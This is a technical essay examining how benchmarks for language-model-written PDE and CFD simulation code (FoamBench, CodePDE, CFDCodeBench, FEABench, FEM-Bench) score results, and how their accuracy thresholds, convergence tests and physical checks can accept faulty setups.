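The NMSE is the square of the relative L2 error, so an NMSE of 10% is a relative error of 32%, and an NMSE of 30% is a relative error of 55%. The median limit in PDEAgent-Bench, 0.23%, is more than a hundred times stricter than FoamBench's limit for full marks. Somasekharan and colleagues justify the 10% limit by saying that, in engineering practice, an "NMSE (or relative error)" below about 10% indicates an accurate simulation. But the two measures aren't interchangeable, because a relative error of 10% is an NMSE of only 1%.

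They also tried other limits. Converted to counts, 29 of the 110 basic cases pass at 1%, 31 at 5%, 37 at 10% and 38 at 15%. They prefer 10% because the number of passes rises most there. That is a weak reason, since the rise doesn't show that the extra cases are correct. The six cases that pass at 10% but not at 5% have relative errors between 22% and 32%. Still, 29 of the 37 cases that pass at 10% also pass at 1%, so most of the passes don't depend on the looser limit.

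Serious setup faults can pass an NMSE threshold of 10%. Suppose the prompt specifies an inlet speed 40% above the tutorial's, but the agent leaves the tutorial's value unchanged. If the velocity everywhere is proportional to the inlet speed, the generated velocities are 29% too low, the NMSE is 8.2%, and the case gets full marks.

A mesh without the obstacle could pass too. In the diamond case, the fluid travels about five units before the run ends, so suppose, as a rough model, that the reference has a wake of still fluid five units long and one unit wide, with fluid moving at 1.25 m/s beside it and at 1 m/s elsewhere. If the agent's mesh has no diamond, the speed is 1 m/s everywhere, and the NMSE for speed is 7.7%. Backflow in a real wake might push this above 10%, but a simulation that leaves out the object under study should fail by a wide margin.

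Errors are even harder to detect in fields with a large constant part. In a layer of fluid between plates at 300 and 301 K, two completely different convection patterns differ by at most 1 K at any point. If the evaluator compares temperatures in kelvin, the NMSE can't exceed about 0.001%. The evaluator would have to compare velocities to detect the difference.

### Results by model and agent

Somasekharan and colleagues tested six language models with Foam-Agent and MetaOpenFOAM. Both agents use files from similar simulations as examples. The table below shows the Foam-Agent results, with the published rates converted to counts.

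| Model | Basic: ran, of 110 | Basic: succeeded | Basic: file similarity | Advanced: ran, of 16 | Advanced: succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92 | 37 | 0.78 | 10 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 31 | 0.77 | 6 | 4 |
| o3-mini | 63 | 29 | 0.77 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 57 | 21 | 0.80 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20 | 15 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 0 | 0.59 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 92 basic cases that ran with Sonnet, 20 got half marks. Another 35, more than a third, got no marks, which means their relative error was above 55%.

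Models can also rank differently by cases run than by cases that succeeded. With MetaOpenFOAM, Sonnet ran 61 basic cases and succeeded on 15, while o3-mini ran 54 and succeeded on 25. Text similarity is a poor predictor of whether a case runs or succeeds. Haiku's files resembled the reference files most closely, yet Haiku had fewer successes than three other models. When Haiku wrote the files in one attempt without an agent, its folder structure scored 0.91, but none of its cases ran.

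These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer agents such as EasyFoam get far more cases to run.

### What copying a tutorial does to the score

*A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows*, a study from February 2026, divides the 16 advanced cases into nine close variants of tutorials and seven flows past obstacles that need a new mesh. For the nine variants, the researchers ran the language model MiniMax-M2.1 in OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent, with two system prompts. With OpenCode's default prompt, four cases reached the required end time. In the other prompt, the researchers told the agent to copy the closest tutorial, change as little as possible and repair errors reported in the log. With this prompt, all nine cases finished and seven had an NMSE below 10%. The files had a mean similarity of 0.92 to the reference files.

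Starting from a tutorial is sensible, and engineers do it too, but a setup copied from one can match the reference without being accurate. If the experts derived the reference from the same tutorial, the two cases probably have the same mesh, numerical schemes and stopping rules, and therefore much of the same numerical error. This shared error cancels out in the comparison, as it did for FEM-Bench's reference functions.

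Success on the tutorial variants therefore shows that the agent found the right tutorial and made the necessary edits, but gives little evidence that it could choose an adequate mesh itself. Results from Somasekharan and colleagues suggest that many of Foam-Agent's successes on the basic cases depend on retrieval. Without retrieval, the number of successes fell from 37 to 27 with Sonnet and from 29 to 1 with o3-mini. Scoring each tutorial unedited would provide a useful baseline, because any variant that an unedited tutorial passes can't show whether the agent followed the prompt.

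The obstacle flows were much harder for MiniMax-M2.1. *A Preliminary Assessment* covers four of the seven. In two, the mesh didn't contain the obstacle. In a third, the agent copied a tutorial's mesh for an off-centre cylinder without changing the cylinder's position or the domain to match the prompt. Only the fourth mesh was usable. With GPT-5.2 instead, the agent built meshes for all four cases and ran each one to the end.

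The evidence for GPT-5.2 is weaker than for the tutorial variants. The researchers slightly modified the prompts for the obstacle flows and judged the results by whether the velocity plots looked plausible, without reporting an NMSE. A plot would reveal a missing diamond, which the NMSE might not, but smaller errors can go unnoticed in a plot.

### FlamePilot's disagreement with the references

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced FlamePilot, an agent for combustion simulations, in *Towards LLM-enabled autonomous combustion research*. All five also worked on the February study. They tested FlamePilot on the 16 advanced cases. All 16 ran, and seven succeeded. The best earlier agent succeeded on four.

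FlamePilot's mean NMSE score was 0.469, or 7.5 points out of 16. Seven cases got full marks, so one must have got half marks and eight got none. Half of its simulations therefore differed from the reference by more than 55%.

Xiao and colleagues blame the point-by-point comparison because, they say, small differences in the mesh, placement of boundary conditions or convergence criteria can produce a large error even when the flow is physically plausible. They inspected the cases by hand, found the flow fields plausible, and judged some of FlamePilot's meshes around complex shapes better than the reference meshes.

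They are right that the formula can reject a sound simulation. Vortices often break away from alternate sides of a cylinder, and their exact timing depends on tiny disturbances. Suppose the wake fills a quarter of the domain and the speed there oscillates between 0.5 and 1.5 m/s, while the rest of the fluid moves at 1 m/s. A simulation with exactly the same average flow, frequency and amplitude as the reference, but opposite timing, would have an NMSE of 44% in the wake and 12% over the whole domain, so it would fail.

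It is less clear that this accounts for eight scores of zero. On smooth, steady flows, mesh differences have little effect on such a loose measure. Even the rod's coarse grid, with h = 1/4, has an NMSE of only 0.28% against the exact solution. Timing differences don't explain much in the diamond case either, because the run ends after roughly one cycle of vortex shedding. A boundary condition in the wrong place is a setup error, which a benchmark should penalize.

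Xiao and colleagues were also assessing their own system. They don't list the affected cases or report any mesh measurements or results on finer meshes. Their claim may be correct for some cases, but readers can't tell from the published evidence how many of the eight were sound. An engineer who didn't know which mesh came from the agent could compare the meshes more fairly, and comparing average drag or shedding frequency would remove the timing problem.

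### FEABench's single target value

Comparing a single value avoids having to match two meshes, and that value is often what an engineer wants. Mudur and colleagues took 15 problems from COMSOL's tutorial collection, covering heat flow, a vibrating beam and the price of a stock option. They checked by hand that each description is complete and that the reference steps produce the target value.

To pass, a solution must export a value within 10% of the target. A language-model judge must also accept that the value matches the requested quantity and isn't one of the software's defaults.

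Because few attempts get that far, FEABench has intermediate scores. One is the share of generated commands that COMSOL executes. Another compares the structure of the finished model with that of the reference model. Several more cover the physics part of the code, such as whether the chosen physics modules exist in COMSOL, whether the code includes the features and properties used in the reference, and whether a boundary condition applies to an object of the right dimension. Mudur and colleagues report only the physics scores for a further 200 problems, which a program extracted from tutorials. Most of these tutorials have no single number to check.

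On the 15 problems, COMSOL executed 79% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's commands. Sonnet's code included 80% of the required features but only 22% of the required properties, such as the temperature on a boundary. As defined, the property score depends on whether the code sets a property, not on the value it sets. A program that held the end of the rod at 0.2 instead of 0 would get full credit for that property.

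Only one problem met the 10% limit, in two experiments with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The target was 18.3 °C and the exported value was 19.999… °C, which is 9.3% too high. COMSOL's default temperature is 20 °C, so the check had accepted a default value, and Mudur and colleagues conclude that the model probably hadn't solved the problem.

The unit also affects this score. In kelvin, the same error is 0.6%, so it would still pass a 1% limit. A relative error in a temperature is meaningful only if the zero point has a physical role in the problem. Dividing the error by the temperature difference that drives the heat flow would be better.

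Mudur and colleagues considered a stricter limit but warned that it could reject a conceptually correct solution that differs from the target because of numerical choices, which is a fair concern for coarse meshes. Changing an input would distinguish a correct solution from the default value more reliably. If the tester raised all the prescribed temperatures by 10 °C, the default would stay at 20 °C, while a linear heat-conduction model's answer would rise by 10 °C.

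Checking against a single target value can still catch many wrong answers. Mudur and colleagues also gave the problems to SWE-agent, a software-engineering agent that wrote Python code instead of COMSOL commands. It produced valid values for 11 problems, but only four of those values were within 10% of the target.

### A right number from a wrong setup

A wrong setup can also give the right number when two faults cancel. In the heated rod example, suppose the agent enters a conductivity of 1.11 instead of 1, which lowers the temperature at the middle from 1 to 0.9. If it also holds the right-hand end at 0.2 instead of 0, the temperature at the middle rises by 0.1, back to 1.

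| Quantity | Correct setup | Setup with both faults | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature at x = 1/4 | 0.707 | 0.686 | −3% |
| Temperature at x = 1/2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Temperature at x = 3/4 | 0.707 | 0.786 | +11% |

A mesh study wouldn't reveal the faults, because the temperature at the middle still converges to the correct value of 1. FoamBench's comparison of the whole field wouldn't reveal them either, since the NMSE is only 1.1%. A second run with one-tenth of the heating would, because the faulty setup gives 0.19 at the middle instead of the correct 0.1.

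A fault may also leave the requested quantity unchanged. In the steady state, all the heat that enters the rod must leave through its ends, so the total heat flow equals the integral of the heating, 2π or about 6.28, whatever the conductivity. If the agent doubled the conductivity, every temperature would be half its correct value, but the total heat flow would still be correct. A benchmark that checked only this total would test the heating term but not the material properties.

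Tuning a model to measurements can also make errors cancel. In Xiao and colleagues' case study, FlamePilot simulated a burner from a published paper, and its first results differed clearly from the experiment. A researcher then picked changes from the agent's suggestions, including a new value for a constant in the turbulence model and a series of runs with different inlet turbulence, and refined the mesh by hand. Agreement improved greatly, but because several things changed at once, it is hard to know whether the new constant corrected the physics or compensated for another error. A better test would be to keep the new constant and compare the model with measurements from a second operating condition.

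### Refining the reference mesh

Neither FoamBench nor the FlamePilot evaluation reports a mesh study of the reference cases. Such a study could estimate the numerical error in each reference.

This could reverse some scores. Suppose a reference simulation gives a drag coefficient of 1.30, and finer meshes give 1.22 and 1.20. The second change is a quarter of the first, so Richardson extrapolation gives about 1.193. An agent that used a better mesh and got 1.21 would fail a 5% limit, because its result is 6.9% from the original reference, though only 1.4% from the extrapolated value. An agent that copied the reference mesh would get 1.30 and pass, even though its result is 9% from the extrapolated value.

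Refining both meshes could also settle part of the dispute over FlamePilot. If the agent's result and the reference approach each other, the original difference came from the meshes. If they converge to different values, the two setups describe different problems, and someone has to compare the boundary conditions and models with the prompt.

The work would be manageable for FoamBench. Its basic cases share 11 tutorials, so about 27 studies would cover most of the benchmark, although variants with much higher speeds may need their own studies. Halving the spacing twice increases a two-dimensional mesh from 10,000 cells to 160,000, which an ordinary workstation can handle.

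An agent that must stay below 10,000 cells may still be unable to match a fully refined reference, so the tolerance would have to allow for the error of a good mesh of that size. For vortex shedding, the refinement study would have to use averages and frequencies, because values at a fixed moment may never settle as the mesh is refined. Many turbulence models use approximate formulas near walls that are valid only for a certain range of cell sizes. With those models, the benchmark's makers would have to keep the cells next to the wall within that range while refining the rest of the mesh.

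## What do the benchmarks' convergence tests establish?

CodePDE and CFDCodeBench compare a program's output with a reference solution and also run the program on several grids, which can expose faults that a single comparison misses. Suppose a program for the heated rod has the spacing 1/20 written into its formula instead of calculating it from the number of grid points. At the middle of the rod, it returns 1.002 on 20 intervals, which matches the correct solver, but 0.252 on 10 intervals and 4.002 on 40. A benchmark that ran the program only on 20 intervals would accept it.

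### Three tests compared

A self-convergence test can accept a program that approaches the solution of the wrong equation, as the rod solver with the coefficient 1.01 showed. If the test checks only whether the differences between grids tend to zero, it can even accept results that don't approach a limit. The sums 1, 1 + 1/2, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on grow without bound, although the differences between successive sums tend to zero.

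Some codes that converge to a wrong solution can be detected by checking that the error against an exact solution falls with each grid refinement. This check misses others, because the error can fall on every grid tested and still level off above zero. An order test, which checks whether the error falls at the expected rate, would usually reveal this.

The table shows how six programs for the rod would do with h = 1/10, 1/20 and 1/40.

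| Program | Differences between grids shrink | Error falls on each refinement | Error falls at second order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solver | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coefficient 1.01 instead of 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Coefficient 0.99 instead of 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| First-order formula at an insulated end | Yes | Yes | No |
| Damping proportional to h² | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Returns 0 everywhere | No differences at all | No | No |

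The two coefficient faults are almost equally large, but with 0.99 the coding error adds to the discretization error instead of partly cancelling it. In that case, the total error falls from 1.85% to 1.22% to 1.06% and levels off at 1.01%. A tester who checked only whether the error fell would accept this program, but the observed order of convergence is 0.60 and then 0.20.

The program with damping multiplies the second derivative by 1 + 10h², as an artificial viscosity tied to the grid might. Its errors are 8.3%, 2.2% and 0.57%, with observed orders of 1.90 and 1.97, so it passes the order test with roughly ten times the error of the correct solver. An order test measures how quickly the error falls, not how large it is, so a benchmark also needs an accuracy limit. A program with a mistake in a term that vanishes for the chosen exact solution would also pass all three tests.

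### CodePDE's test

In CodePDE, Li and colleagues use a self-convergence test, which checks whether ‖u_h − u_{h/2}‖ tends to 0 as the spacing h does. They say this ensures that the numerical solution remains stable and consistent as the resolution increases. The test is good at exposing instability, but it doesn't establish consistency, which in numerical analysis means that the discrete equations approach the stated differential equation. The solver with the coefficient 1.01 passes the test even though its equations don't approach the stated one.

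The reaction–diffusion test uses grids of 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 points. The Darcy flow test uses grids with 71, 106, 141, 211 and 421 points per side. In both tests, the evaluator compares each coarser solution with the program's own solution on the finest grid, rather than with the next finer one. It then calculates a convergence order from each neighbouring pair of differences and averages these orders.

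This procedure overestimates the order. For a first-order method on the reaction–diffusion grids, the three differences are in the ratio 7 : 3 : 1, which gives orders of 1.22 and 1.58, with an average of 1.40. For a second-order method, the average is 2.20. When a model revises its programs, the prompt includes the measured order as an indicator of performance, so the bias can also affect the revisions.

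Li and colleagues describe the pass rule in two ways. In one, a solver passes if the difference between successive solutions decreases, and in the other it passes if the error decreases "at an expected rate". They don't say what rate they expect or how far below it a solver may fall and still pass.

The test refines only the spatial grid, so it can miss errors in time stepping. For example, if the initial state is the same everywhere, a reaction–diffusion program that takes one large Euler step computes the same wrong value on every grid, and the differences between grids are zero.

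Li and colleagues print a reaction–diffusion solver generated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that has another fault the test can't detect. The program forces every value into the range from 0 to 1 after each time step. This is harmless if u is a concentration within that range, but two of the test's five initial states are negative everywhere. For these, the program returns zero at every later time on every grid, while the true solution stays negative and moves away from zero. Because the wrong results agree exactly across grids, these two states can only make the program look better.

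### GPT-4o mini's low failure rate

Li and colleagues report that GPT-4o mini's programs failed the convergence test only 8.6% of the time. They attribute this to the model's preference for simple first-order methods, and they warn that a low failure rate alone isn't enough to judge a model's ability. A more serious problem is that many of its Burgers and Darcy programs seem to have passed even though they were too inaccurate to have solved the equation. The best of the 32 Burgers programs had a relative error of 0.993, and the best of the Darcy programs had an error of 1.00.

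Whether they did depends on which programs the 8.6% covers, and Li and colleagues don't say. After debugging, 141 of the model's 160 programs ran, including all 32 for the Burgers equation and 20 for Darcy flow. The other 19 are 11.9% of the total, so if the 8.6% covers all 160 programs, it doesn't count crashes as failures.

If the 8.6% failure rate covers the 141 programs that ran, about 12 failed the convergence test. Those 141 include 52 programs for the Burgers and Darcy equations, all with errors of at least 99%, so at least 40 of the 52 must have passed. If the 8.6% is instead an average of separate rates for the five equations, at least 39 of the 52 passed. If it leaves out Burgers and Darcy, it isn't evidence about those programs.

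The test problems can also differ from the scored ones. The reaction–diffusion test uses its own initial states and, to save computing time, covers only a tenth of the scored time span. If the Burgers test is similar, a program could behave well over the test's short run and go wrong later. Many non-solutions probably passed, but only results for individual programs could confirm this.

For the compressible Navier–Stokes equations, the average failure rate was 60.5%, and it is again unclear whether this includes programs that crashed. Among the 11 models with published execution rates, 38.6% of the programs for these equations still didn't run after debugging. If the 60.5% includes crashes, only about 22 percentage points of it, roughly a third, come from programs that ran. If it excludes crashes, well over half of the programs that ran failed to converge.

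Some of these failures may come from the time step. In an explicit scheme, which calculates each new state directly from the old one, the largest stable step for a viscous term is proportional to h². A program with a fixed step barely small enough for the scored grid will therefore become unstable on a finer one. This is a weakness in a solver that accepts any grid, but the program may still be accurate on the grid the user needs.

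### CFDCodeBench's refinement check

Somasekharan and colleagues compare the program's output with an outside reference on each grid, so their check is closer to a test against an exact solution. The reference for each of the 24 problems is either a formula or the output of an expert-written Python program. Seventeen problems come from teaching material, and the other seven are harder examples from the Dedalus package.

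The evaluator refines both the grid and the time step, then compares the solution at the final time with the reference again. The program gets a convergence score of 1 if the error has fallen and 0 otherwise. To count as a success, the program must also run and have an NMSE of at most 10%, the same accuracy limit as in FoamBench.

Somasekharan and colleagues don't give the number of grids or the refinement factor, or explain how they refine a submission. The model has to write a complete script, and the prompt doesn't set the number of grid points, so the model chooses the grid and writes it into the code. To refine the grid, a person or another program has to find the grid settings in the script and change them without breaking anything else.

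A program with a large fault can pass, because any fall in the error is enough. Suppose a program for the rod uses a coefficient of 0.8 instead of 1. Its errors on the three grids are 26.0%, 25.3% and 25.1%. The error falls from each grid to the next and the NMSE is below 7%, so the program meets all the conditions for success even though it converges to an answer that is 25% too high.

A sound program can fail a convergence test if the reference was computed on a finite grid. In the earlier rod example, the reference was computed with h = 1/20. If a program matches that reference at the same h, refining it to h = 1/40 raises its measured error from zero to 0.15%, so it would get a convergence score of 0. This could affect programs that reproduce a published tutorial, because the tutorial's own code may be the reference. Using a formula or a much finer grid for the reference would solve the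 problem.

The best models succeeded on about 14% of the problems. Three of the 24 problems would be 12.5% and four would be 16.7%, so the published rate may average several runs or leave out problems that don't suit the check. Most of the commercial models wrote scripts that ran for more than 60% of the problems, so most of those scripts must have failed on accuracy, convergence or both.

### When the model chooses the method

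An order test needs an expected order, which a benchmark doesn't have in advance if it lets the model choose the method. Supplying one afterwards can be hard, and two of the reaction–diffusion programs that Li and colleagues print show why.

GPT-4o's program uses a second-order method for diffusion in time and Euler's first-order method for the reaction. But the program sets the time step proportional to h², so the first-order time error also falls as h². With central differences in space, the program should show an order of 2 when the grid is refined.

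Claude 3.7 Sonnet's program uses a spectral method in space and a fixed time step of 10⁻⁶. On a smooth problem, the spatial error soon becomes negligible, leaving time and rounding errors that spatial refinement doesn't reduce. The observed order, measured against an exact solution, would then drop towards 0, even if the error were tiny.

Li and colleagues asked the language models o3 and o4-mini to classify the numerical methods in the generated Burgers programs. A benchmark could use a similar procedure to predict each program's order of convergence, but it would also need to know how the program sets its time step. If the model misclassified a method, the benchmark could fail a correct program.

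A simpler option is to set a minimum rate of convergence. On a smooth problem, a first-order method should halve the error each time the spacing is halved, if the time step shrinks too. A benchmark could require the error to fall by a factor of at least 1.7, unless it is already below a small limit. The program with the coefficient 0.99 would fail at once because its error falls by a factor of only 1.5. The program with the first-order formula at the insulated end would pass, which seems reasonable when the task doesn't ask for second-order accuracy.

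Alternatively, the benchmark could have the model report the order of its method in space and time, then test whether the code achieves it. Reporting a low order would make the test easier to pass, but the error would still have to fall towards zero, even if slowly, and a separate limit on accuracy and running time would penalize an inefficient method.

Either test would work best with manufactured solutions that the model hasn't seen. The evaluator could pass the source term and boundary values to the program as arrays of numbers, so that the program couldn't return a formula copied from the prompt. The program would also need to take the grid spacing as an argument. PDEAgent-Bench has manufactured solutions for most of its problems but doesn't test programs on a second mesh.

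Calculating the observed order of convergence takes only a few lines of code. evoxels' *Appendix* describes a convergence test for a Python package that runs simulations on voxel grids, which divide a volume into small boxes. The test applies a numerical operator to a chosen function on a series of grids and compares each result with the one given by the operator's exact formula. The observed order is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the relative error against the logarithm of the grid spacing. One example checks the Laplace operator, the sum of the second derivatives, with no flux through the boundary.

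For the rod's difference formula and u = sin(πx), this procedure gives errors of 0.820%, 0.205% and 0.051%, and a slope of 2.00. The program never has to solve an equation, so the procedure takes little compute but doesn't test the time stepping or the algebraic solver. It can also be too strict, because a boundary formula can be one order less accurate than the interior formula without changing the order of the solution.

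The solver-writing agent in the survey by Wan and colleagues, mentioned earlier, already applies a similar check to its own code.

### Sound programs that fail

A correct program can fall short of its expected order of convergence when the solution has a jump. Suppose a program spreads a shock over one cell of width h, on an interval of length 1, and the error is 0.5 in that cell and zero elsewhere. The mean absolute error is then 0.5h and the root-mean-square error is 0.5√h, so halving h halves the first but reduces the second by a factor of only 1.41. CodePDE uses the root-mean-square error, so a shock can lower the measured order to about 1/2. This probably doesn't explain the failures on its compressible Navier–Stokes problems, because their viscosity of 0.1 is large enough to smooth most shocks over many cells. CFDCodeBench does include problems with true shocks, such as a shock tube,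 but its test only requires the error to fall as the grid is refined.

Jumps in material properties have a similar effect. The permeability in CodePDE's Darcy problems is piecewise constant, and the evaluator makes coarser grids by keeping only every second, third, fourth or sixth value in each direction. The boundary between two materials can therefore move slightly from grid to grid.

A rod made of two materials shows the consequence. The conductivity is 1 on the first third and 4 on the rest, the ends are held at temperatures 0 and 1, and there is no heat source inside the rod. The exact heat flow is 2. If a program has to place the joint at the nearest grid point, its errors in the heat flow for h = 1/10, 1/20, 1/40 and 1/80 are 5.3%, 2.4%, 1.3% and 0.6%. The error roughly halves each time, so the order is about 1, even though the program exactly solves each of the four problems with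 the moved joint.

Even a smooth solution can be too steep for the grid to resolve. One CFDCodeBench problem uses the Burgers equation with ν = 0.07 on an interval of length 2π. Its analytical solution contains a front about 0.13 wide by the final time. The table shows how well a central difference reproduces the slope at the steepest point of such a front.

| Grid intervals | Error in the slope | Observed order |
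|---|---|---|
| 25 | 74% | – |
| 50 | 51% | 0.5 |
| 100 | 23% | 1.1 |
| 200 | 7.3% | 1.7 |
| 400 | 2.0% | 1.9 |

The formula is second-order, but it would appear first-order in a test that stopped at 100 intervals. A smoother test problem would give the correct order on much coarser grids.

The way the evaluator refines a program can also cause failures. For the one-dimensional heat equation, a common explicit scheme is stable only if ν Δt/h² is at most 1/2, where Δt is the time step. If a program runs at 0.3 and the evaluator halves both h and Δt, the value doubles to 0.6 and the solution blows up. Refinement can also make a program exceed the time limit. In two dimensions, halving the spacing and the time step multiplies the work by about eight, so a script that took 10 seconds would need about 80, which is over CFDCodeBench's default limit of 60 seconds.

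Grids can also be too fine for the computer's arithmetic. GPT-4o's reaction–diffusion program stores its values in single precision, where numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ apart. At each time step, it adds Δt·u(1 − u) to u for the reaction. The time step shrinks with h², so on fine grids this increase becomes smaller than the gap between neighbouring numbers.

| Grid points | Increase per step at u = 0.5 | Increase after rounding | Error |
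|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 7.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.7 × 10⁻⁷ | +2% |
| 512 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ | −6% |
| 1,024 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | +25% |
| 2,048 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | −100% |

With 2,048 points, the line that adds the reaction no longer changes u at this value. The diffusion step also rounds, so the error in the full solution is hard to predict. CodePDE's convergence test compares the other three solutions with the one on this finest grid, which may be the least accurate of the four. Running the program again in double precision would show whether a failure came from rounding or from a mistake in the method.

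## What can checks of physical laws and equation residuals catch without a reference?

The equations determine some properties of every correct solution, so an evaluator can check for these without knowing the solution. For example, if a rod has insulated ends and no heater, its total heat must stay constant. ExtFoamBench's limits on lost mass and negative temperatures are checks of this kind. An evaluator can also put a computed solution back into the governing equation and measure what is left over, which is called the equation residual. These checks need only one run and no stored answer, but many wrong solutions pass them.

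### Conservation, positivity and symmetry

A conservation check can expose a wrong shock speed. In the Burgers equation without viscosity, a jump from u = 1 on the left to u = 0 on the right should move right at speed 1/2, and the total of u over the domain should grow by 0.5 per unit of time. If a programmer writes the advection term as u ∂u/∂x and takes each difference from the upstream side, the jump stands still, because the difference is zero to the left of the jump and u is zero to the right. The program is stable and every value looks plausible, but the total doesn't grow, so the program fails the check.

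A conservation check misses errors that move a quantity to the wrong place without adding or removing any. For example, a wave that travels at speed 0.2 instead of 0.1 still has the right total at all times. *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) applies a conservation check to the heat equation with insulated ends. The language model Llama-3.1-8B predicted the temperatures without writing a solver, and its predictions conserved heat better than finite-difference solvers on coarse grids. Better conservation alone doesn't make the predictions more accurate, because repeating the initial temperature profile forever would conserve heat perfectly.

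Positivity checks can catch an unstable time step. Suppose the simplest explicit scheme for the heat equation is run with ν Δt/h² = 0.6, starting from a temperature of 1 at one grid point and 0 elsewhere. After one step, that point is at −0.2 and its two neighbours are at 0.6. Replacing negative values with zero would make the result pass the positivity check, but it would also raise the total heat from 1 to 1.2, which a conservation check would reveal. The reaction–diffusion program by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that forces every value into the range from 0 to 1 would also pass any positivity check.

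Correct programs can fail a check for negative values. For example, the Lax–Wendroff method, a standard second-order scheme for moving waves, produces a value of −0.125 after one step next to a jump from 0 to 1 when the Courant number is 0.5. Whether the negative value matters depends on what the user does with the result. A slightly negative concentration may be harmless in a plot but crash a program that takes its logarithm.

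Symmetry checks apply when the problem is symmetric. On the heated rod, the temperatures at x = 1/4 and x = 3/4 must be equal. If the setup holds the right-hand end at 0.2 instead of 0, these temperatures are 0.757 and 0.857, so the check catches the fault. If both ends are held at 0.2, every temperature is 0.2 too high, but the solution is still symmetric, so the check misses the fault.

### The beam element in FEM-Bench

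The supplied tests for FEM-Bench's beam task include checks of symmetry and rigid-body motion. The stiffness matrix must be symmetric because, in linear elasticity, a unit displacement at one point produces the same force at a second point as a unit displacement at the second produces at the first. A sign error in one off-diagonal entry breaks this symmetry.

A free beam can also move in six independent ways without deforming, by sliding in three directions and turning about three axes. None of these motions should require force, so the beam's stiffness matrix must have six zero eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue is the factor that relates a particular pattern of displacement to the forces it needs.

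The matrix with the two bending inertias swapped passes both checks. The first test by Mohammadzadeh and colleagues catches it by comparing individual entries with their formulas. For the beam in that test, one entry should be 1.8 × 10¹² but is 2.4 × 10¹² in the swapped matrix. The second test clamps one end of the beam, loads the other, and requires the deflection to match beam theory, FL³/(3EI), to within one part in a billion. The swapped matrix fails this test too.

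The comment on the rigid-body check mentions six modes, but the assertion requires only that at least one eigenvalue have a magnitude below 10⁻¹⁰. Sliding the beam along its length provides one zero eigenvalue, so a matrix could pass without the other five modes. For example, if a programmer left out every term that links sideways displacement to rotation, turning the beam without bending it would require force in the model. The matrix would have only four zero eigenvalues but still pass. The same test compares matrix entries, which would catch this mistake because the entries include one of the missing terms for each bending direction.

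Both tests would also miss a sign error in the entry that links the sideways displacements of the two ends, if the programmer wrote +12EI/L³ instead of −12EI/L³ in both symmetric positions. The first test doesn't compare this entry with its formula, and the second doesn't use it because one end is clamped. With this error, the code would calculate a force of about 38,000 newtons at each end, instead of zero, when the whole beam from the second test moves sideways by 1 mm in its stiffer direction.

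Counting all six zero eigenvalues would catch this fault. The limit for treating an eigenvalue as zero would have to be relative to the largest one, which is about 10¹³ in the first test, because rounding alone can turn a zero into roughly 0.001. FEM-Bench scores model-written functions against a reference function, which would also expose the wrong sign. The gap matters to someone who uses the supplied tests alone.

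### Applying the checks to the heated rod

The following table shows the results of four checks on several versions of the rod solver. To check the heat balance, the tester calculates the heat flow out of the ends with the program's own coefficient and compares it with the heating in the problem statement, summed over the grid points. To calculate the residual, the tester puts the computed temperatures into the correct equation, using the usual central difference, and divides the result by the size of the heating f. All rows except the last use h = 1/40.

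| Version of the solver | Positive | Symmetric | Heat balances | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient 1.01 instead of 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.99% |
| Heating halved | Yes | Yes | No | 50% |
| Sign of the heating reversed | No | Yes | No | 200% |
| Iteration stopped at 0.677 | Yes | Yes | No | 32% |
| Right-hand end at 0.2 | Yes | No | Yes | 0 |
| Both ends at 0.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
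| No mistake, but h = 1/4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |

The solver with the 1% coefficient fault passes all three physical checks. Its temperatures are too low by a factor of 1.01 and its coefficient is too high by the same factor, so the two errors cancel in the heat flow. With the same temperatures and the correct coefficient, the flow would be 6.22 instead of 6.28, and the balance would be 0.99% short.

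The residual of this solver is also 0.99% of f, and is the same on every grid. The program therefore fails at a tolerance of 0.5% but passes at 1%. Checking the residual is still better than comparing the solution with the exact answer at h = 1/10, where the grid error hides most of the fault.

The result depends on how the tester calculates the derivative. If the tester uses a much more accurate formula than the solver does, the residual includes the solver's discretization error. At h = 1/10, the residual would then be 0.83% for the correct solver and 0.17% for the faulty one, so the faulty solver would again look better.

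### What a small residual leaves open

A residual calculated with the solver's own formula gives no evidence about which equation the program solves. The faulty solver finds temperatures for which −1.01u″ − f is zero on the grid. If the tester copies that expression from the program, the residual is zero apart from iteration and rounding errors. This is an iterative residual, which measures how well the program has solved its own algebraic equations. The tester should instead write the residual from the problem statement.

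Even with the right equation, the size of the residual can be very different from the size of the error. Suppose the heating is 9π² sin(3πx), so the exact temperature is sin(3πx), and a program returns sin(3πx) + 0.1 sin(πx). The error is 10%, but the residual is only 1.1% of the heating. For the original rod, adding a ripple of 0.001 sin(10πx) to the exact solution gives an error of 0.1% and a residual of 10%. Taking two derivatives amplifies short waves far more than long ones, so a residual tolerance can accept a large smooth error but reject a much smaller ripple.

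Rounding can have the same effect as a ripple. If a program stores the rod's temperatures in single precision on 1,000 intervals, the rounding errors are about 3 × 10⁻⁸ at most. Computing the residual involves dividing by h², which makes these errors a million times larger. The residual can then reach about 1% of the peak heating even though the temperatures are practically exact.

Boundary and initial data need their own checks because the equation applies only inside the domain and has many solutions there. The rod with one end at 0.2 has the temperature sin(πx) + 0.2x, and the second derivative of 0.2x is zero, so the added term doesn't change the residual. For a cooling rod with no heater, a program that starts from twice the right temperature satisfies the heat equation at every later time. A program that returns zero everywhere also satisfies it, along with the boundary conditions if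 both ends are held at zero. An evaluator can catch these faults by comparing the first stored state with the initial data and the end values with the boundary data.

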